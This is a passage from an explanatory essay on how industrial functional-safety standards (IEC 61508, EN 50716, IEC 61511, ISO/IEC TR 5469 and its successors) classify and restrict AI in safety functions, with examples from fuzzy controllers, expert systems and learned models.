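On the broad reading, the standard advises against any AI in a safety function. Analog Devices reads it this way, saying that AI is not recommended above SIL 1 and giving excessive complexity as a main objection. In *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*, a university course text, Lundteigen goes further and writes that the 2010 edition "does not permit" AI. That is stronger than the same text's definition of NR (not recommended), which allows a company to use such a technique if it can justify doing so. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety systems reprinted by the Bureau of Indian Standards (2024), also states that some international standards explicitly forbid AI, but does not name them in that passage.

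Lundteigen has a better argument, which does not depend on the AI entry. Under IEC 61508, safety software should have certain properties, four of which are hard to achieve with a trained model. The software's specification has to be correct, but training data only imply a specification. The software should be free of design faults, but nobody can review a trained function as they would review code. It should be simple enough to understand and verify fully. It also has to behave predictably whenever it is needed, but a model trained on incomplete data may behave unexpectedly.

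These objections apply much less to the older techniques. ELEKTRA's engineers could compare each rule with the railway's safety principles, and a fuzzy controller with 24 rules always gives the same output for the same inputs. All four properties are difficult to achieve in a network that recognises pedestrians.

The AI entry is therefore better read narrowly, though the broad reading is a fair prediction of how an assessor would judge a large neural network in a SIL 3 function. Confusing the two readings did the most harm to small rule-based systems, because a company that believed in a general ban on AI could reject them without checking whether they met the other requirements.

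### Railways and process plants

The railway software standard has moved towards the broad reading. The older version, EN 50128, listed "artificial intelligence – fault correction", much as IEC 61508 does. iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, which describes a planned amendment to the current standard, EN 50716, gives the corresponding entry as "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning", which is not limited to fault correction. For software with only "basic integrity", the category below SIL 1, the table makes no recommendation for or against it.

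The amendment would limit the effect of this wider wording. It would remind readers that the table is mainly about the architecture of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools. It would also acknowledge AI's potential in areas that are not safety-critical, and give examples.

Process plants follow IEC 61511, which in the United States replaced ANSI/ISA-84.01, a 1996 standard from the automation society ISA. Lundteigen explains that IEC 61511 is tailored to companies that build protection systems from certified devices. A plant that wanted a learned model in its shutdown logic would normally need a certified device containing one, and the device's maker would have to satisfy IEC 61508.

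Ordinary programming restrictions can also keep AI out without mentioning it. Lundteigen reports that ABB, which makes industrial control systems, does not allow loops in one of the programming languages for its safety controller when the program carries out a safety function. An expert system's inference engine needs a loop to keep rechecking its rules. The tank's two fuzzy rules need no loop because the controller can evaluate each of them once per cycle. Such a restriction separates programs by how predictably they run, which matters more to safety engineers than whether the programs are called AI.

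### Attempts to write positive rules

Few documents explained how to use the older techniques safely. The American nuclear guidelines for checking expert systems were the most detailed, but they were written for one industry. In the late 1990s, a European research project called Safe-KBS looked for a way to develop and certify knowledge-based systems, the wider family that includes expert systems, for safety-critical equipment. It did not lead to an international standard, and by then the market for expert systems had shrunk.

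An international standard for fuzzy control, IEC 61131-7, published in 2000, defines a language for writing fuzzy programs on industrial controllers. The programmer specifies the membership functions, the rules, the operations that stand for "and" and "or", and the method of defuzzification. Specifying all of these removes a source of error. If an engineer copied only the tank's rules from one manufacturer's controller to another's, the valve could receive different commands because the two controllers used different methods of defuzzification.

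IEC 61131-7 is a programming standard. It helps engineers write and exchange fuzzy programs, but they must show by other means that the plant will be stable or safe. When it was published, the Sendai subway had been running for 13 years, and the trials at MIT and BR1 were over. The language it defines is still used in research software such as the open-source library jFuzzyLogic, but it played no part in the approvals that made fuzzy control respectable.

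### Sorting AI by its use and how well engineers can check it

ISO and IEC published TR 5469 in January 2024. It contains guidance rather than requirements, and replaces a single verdict on AI with two questions: what the AI does, and whether engineers can check it with existing methods. The first question gives six usage levels, shown here with invented examples:

| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
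|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety system, and can make decisions automatically | A network that triggers emergency braking |
| A2 | Part of a safety system, but does not make its decisions | A model that reports a drifting sensor |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automatic decisions | A tool that generates shutdown logic |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot | A tool that helps to design a diagnostic display |
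| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A controller that runs a plant close to its trip limits |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A program that plans deliveries on an isolated computer |

The answer to the second question puts a technology in one of three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology using existing safety standards. Class II technology needs additional methods. For Class III, no known set of methods yet reduces the risk enough. At level D, existing safety concepts are sufficient for any class because the technology is kept separate from the safety function.

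A controller can belong to Class I if engineers set its numbers by hand, because reviewers can assess the knowledge behind those numbers. This would include a small fuzzy controller like the one on the steam engine. The newer guidance therefore treats the simplest AI much like other software, which agrees with the narrow reading of IEC 61508. A single product can also have parts in different classes. In an example from the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a neural network's program libraries are in Class I, while the trained model they run is more likely in Class II or III.

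A controller can be outside the protection system and still not qualify for level D. The text's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. By that example, Sendai's fuzzy controller and Yokogawa's learned controllers probably belong at level C. These levels are stricter than the old division into safety and non-safety equipment.

For Class II, the report divides an AI system into three stages: acquiring data, learning from them and producing outputs. At each stage, engineers choose the properties they want, then methods for achieving them, then criteria for accepting the result. One of the report's examples is a network that interprets images from a car's camera. Its engineers have to work out how to specify what a pedestrian looks like, how to tell whether driving conditions still resemble the training data, and whether a small change to an image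 could change the network's output.

An annex reviews the tables of IEC 61508 row by row to see which methods still work for learned models. Some apply unchanged, but others lose much of their meaning, such as the requirement that tests exercise every branch of a program. In conventional code with ten if-statements, a tester has to construct cases that take both branches of each one. A neural network typically contains no such statements, so a single image may run nearly all its code, and full coverage then reveals almost nothing about how the network will handle the next image.

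The annex says only that the row on AI fault correction is under review for future editions. It says the same about the row on dynamic reconfiguration, but adds that a robot changing its own weights as it learns could count as dynamic reconfiguration. If so, that row is a better basis for the advice against learning in service than the better-known row on AI fault correction.

### Ladkin's objection from adaptive control

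Ladkin argues that TR 5469 does not fit adaptive control, such as the learning networks on NASA's F-15. Ladkin quotes a description of AI as a model, which contains knowledge, and an algorithm that uses the model to produce an output such as a prediction. The algorithm is like a software library and contains little knowledge of the application. This description suits a program that answers questions about medical scans, because one part can store what the program has learned about anatomy while another queries it.

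A flight controller, by contrast, receives a fixed set of measurements and does not choose questions to ask. It sends commands to the control surfaces, which move the aircraft and so change the next measurements. The controller contains both the AI and the knowledge of the task, and a wrong command can cause harm directly. Ladkin concludes that the report does not address the safety of adaptive controllers.

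Part of this objection does not apply to the published text, whose wording differs from the passage Ladkin quotes. That text describes a model that computes an output from its parameters, which hold the knowledge. A neural controller fits this description because its weights are the parameters and its commands are the output. Ladkin also acknowledges that a prediction is only one example of an output.

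The rest of the objection still holds. According to a note to the report's three-stage diagram, the diagram leaves out feedback loops for AI that changes the situation it is responding to, as every controller does. The classification also permits learning in service only at level D, which is for AI that cannot affect safety. The F-15's networks moved the aircraft's tail surfaces, so they could hardly meet that condition and would not fit the classification. Engineers who want such a controller still have to rely on the limits, monitors and simulations that NASA used.

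### The successors in 2026

The main successor to TR 5469 is ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification in several parts that is meant to turn guidance into requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's page on part 1, lists three subjects: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Engineers are to use the specification together with existing safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, says the specification applies to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise, so it will cover expert systems and fuzzy controllers as well as learned models.

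ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* record for part 1 shows that the project began in May 2024. A separate ISO/IEC record shows that part 3, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when a comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

ISA (2024), in slides from a safety and security event, describes how the technical report could eventually lead, through TS 22440, to a harmonised European standard, which companies can use to show that a product complies with EU law. The slides also predict that certification bodies will in effect require such documents before they become full standards, and call IEC 61508 "somewhat outdated". Lundteigen's text, which cites guidance from 2026, still lists the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 as current. Until a new edition replaces it, its entry on AI remains in force alongside newer guidance that takes a different approach.

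Carmakers got a dedicated document sooner. The engineer at Analog Devices could find no mention of AI in ISO 26262, their general standard for the safety of electronics. In theory, that left carmakers with the advice in IEC 61508, even as AI spread through new automotive technology. ISO (2024) published ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI in road vehicles and explains how to apply ISO 26262 to it. A committee can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard. In February 2026 the list of new work at ISO (2026) included a proposal for a part 1 on definitions and concepts, which suggests that the committee plans to divide the subject into several parts.

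Aviation is developing its own standards for AI. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency opened a consultation on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, after several years of concept papers. Two industry bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have been writing a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and approving aircraft products that use machine learning. Its first edition concentrates on models that finish learning before approval, so it too leaves for later controllers that keep learning in use, such as the F-15's.

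### Harm prevented, delay and the label "not safety-related"

It is hard to show that the advice in IEC 61508 prevented accidents, because nobody can count the dangerous systems that companies decided not to build. The burst tank is the best argument for the advice. A program that explains away alarming data is dangerous when the data are right, and a plant that can shut down safely hardly needs one. It was reasonable in the 1990s to ask developers to justify such a program in writing, and it still is.

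The evidence that IEC 61508's advice against AI in safety functions delayed useful systems is mixed. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) argues that the standard has "practically" forbidden AI in much critical infrastructure and held back cleaner energy for decades. One of its examples is AI that reduces the carbon emissions of coal-fired power stations. But a program that improves combustion belongs to the ordinary control system, like the fuzzy controllers in cement kilns, so the advice doesn't apply to it. If companies rejected such programs because of the standard, they were probably reading it more broadly than its text supports.

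The standard also came too late to explain why the older techniques stalled. Its first edition appeared between 1998 and 2000, after most of the early commercial expert systems had fallen into disuse and years after regulators first hesitated over Sendai. It more plausibly delayed later uses, such as a model that looks for failing sensors inside a shutdown system. Such a model's errors might do little harm if conventional diagnostics remained in place, but an assessor could still read the entry as covering it.

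The standard also gave companies a reason to put AI in equipment that they could label as not safety-related. IEC 61508 permits this label for an ordinary controller if it is separate from the protection system and the company assumes that it fails dangerously at least once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. The company can then use any controller it likes, provided the protection system is reliable enough to handle failures at the assumed rate. For example, if the company assumes one dangerous failure every 100,000 hours and can tolerate an accident only once in 100,000 years, the protection system may miss no more than about one demand in 8,800, which requires SIL 3.

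This arrangement fails when the software's classification doesn't reflect what it does. Suppose a plant installs a learned model that suppresses nuisance alarms, and classes it as a convenience for operators. The plant's safety analysis relies on an operator responding to a high-pressure alarm within ten minutes. If the model suppresses that alarm, it disables a safety measure, even though it sends no command to a valve. Under TR 5469, the model would be at least level C, and its developers would have to examine its effect on safety alarms before the plant switched it on.
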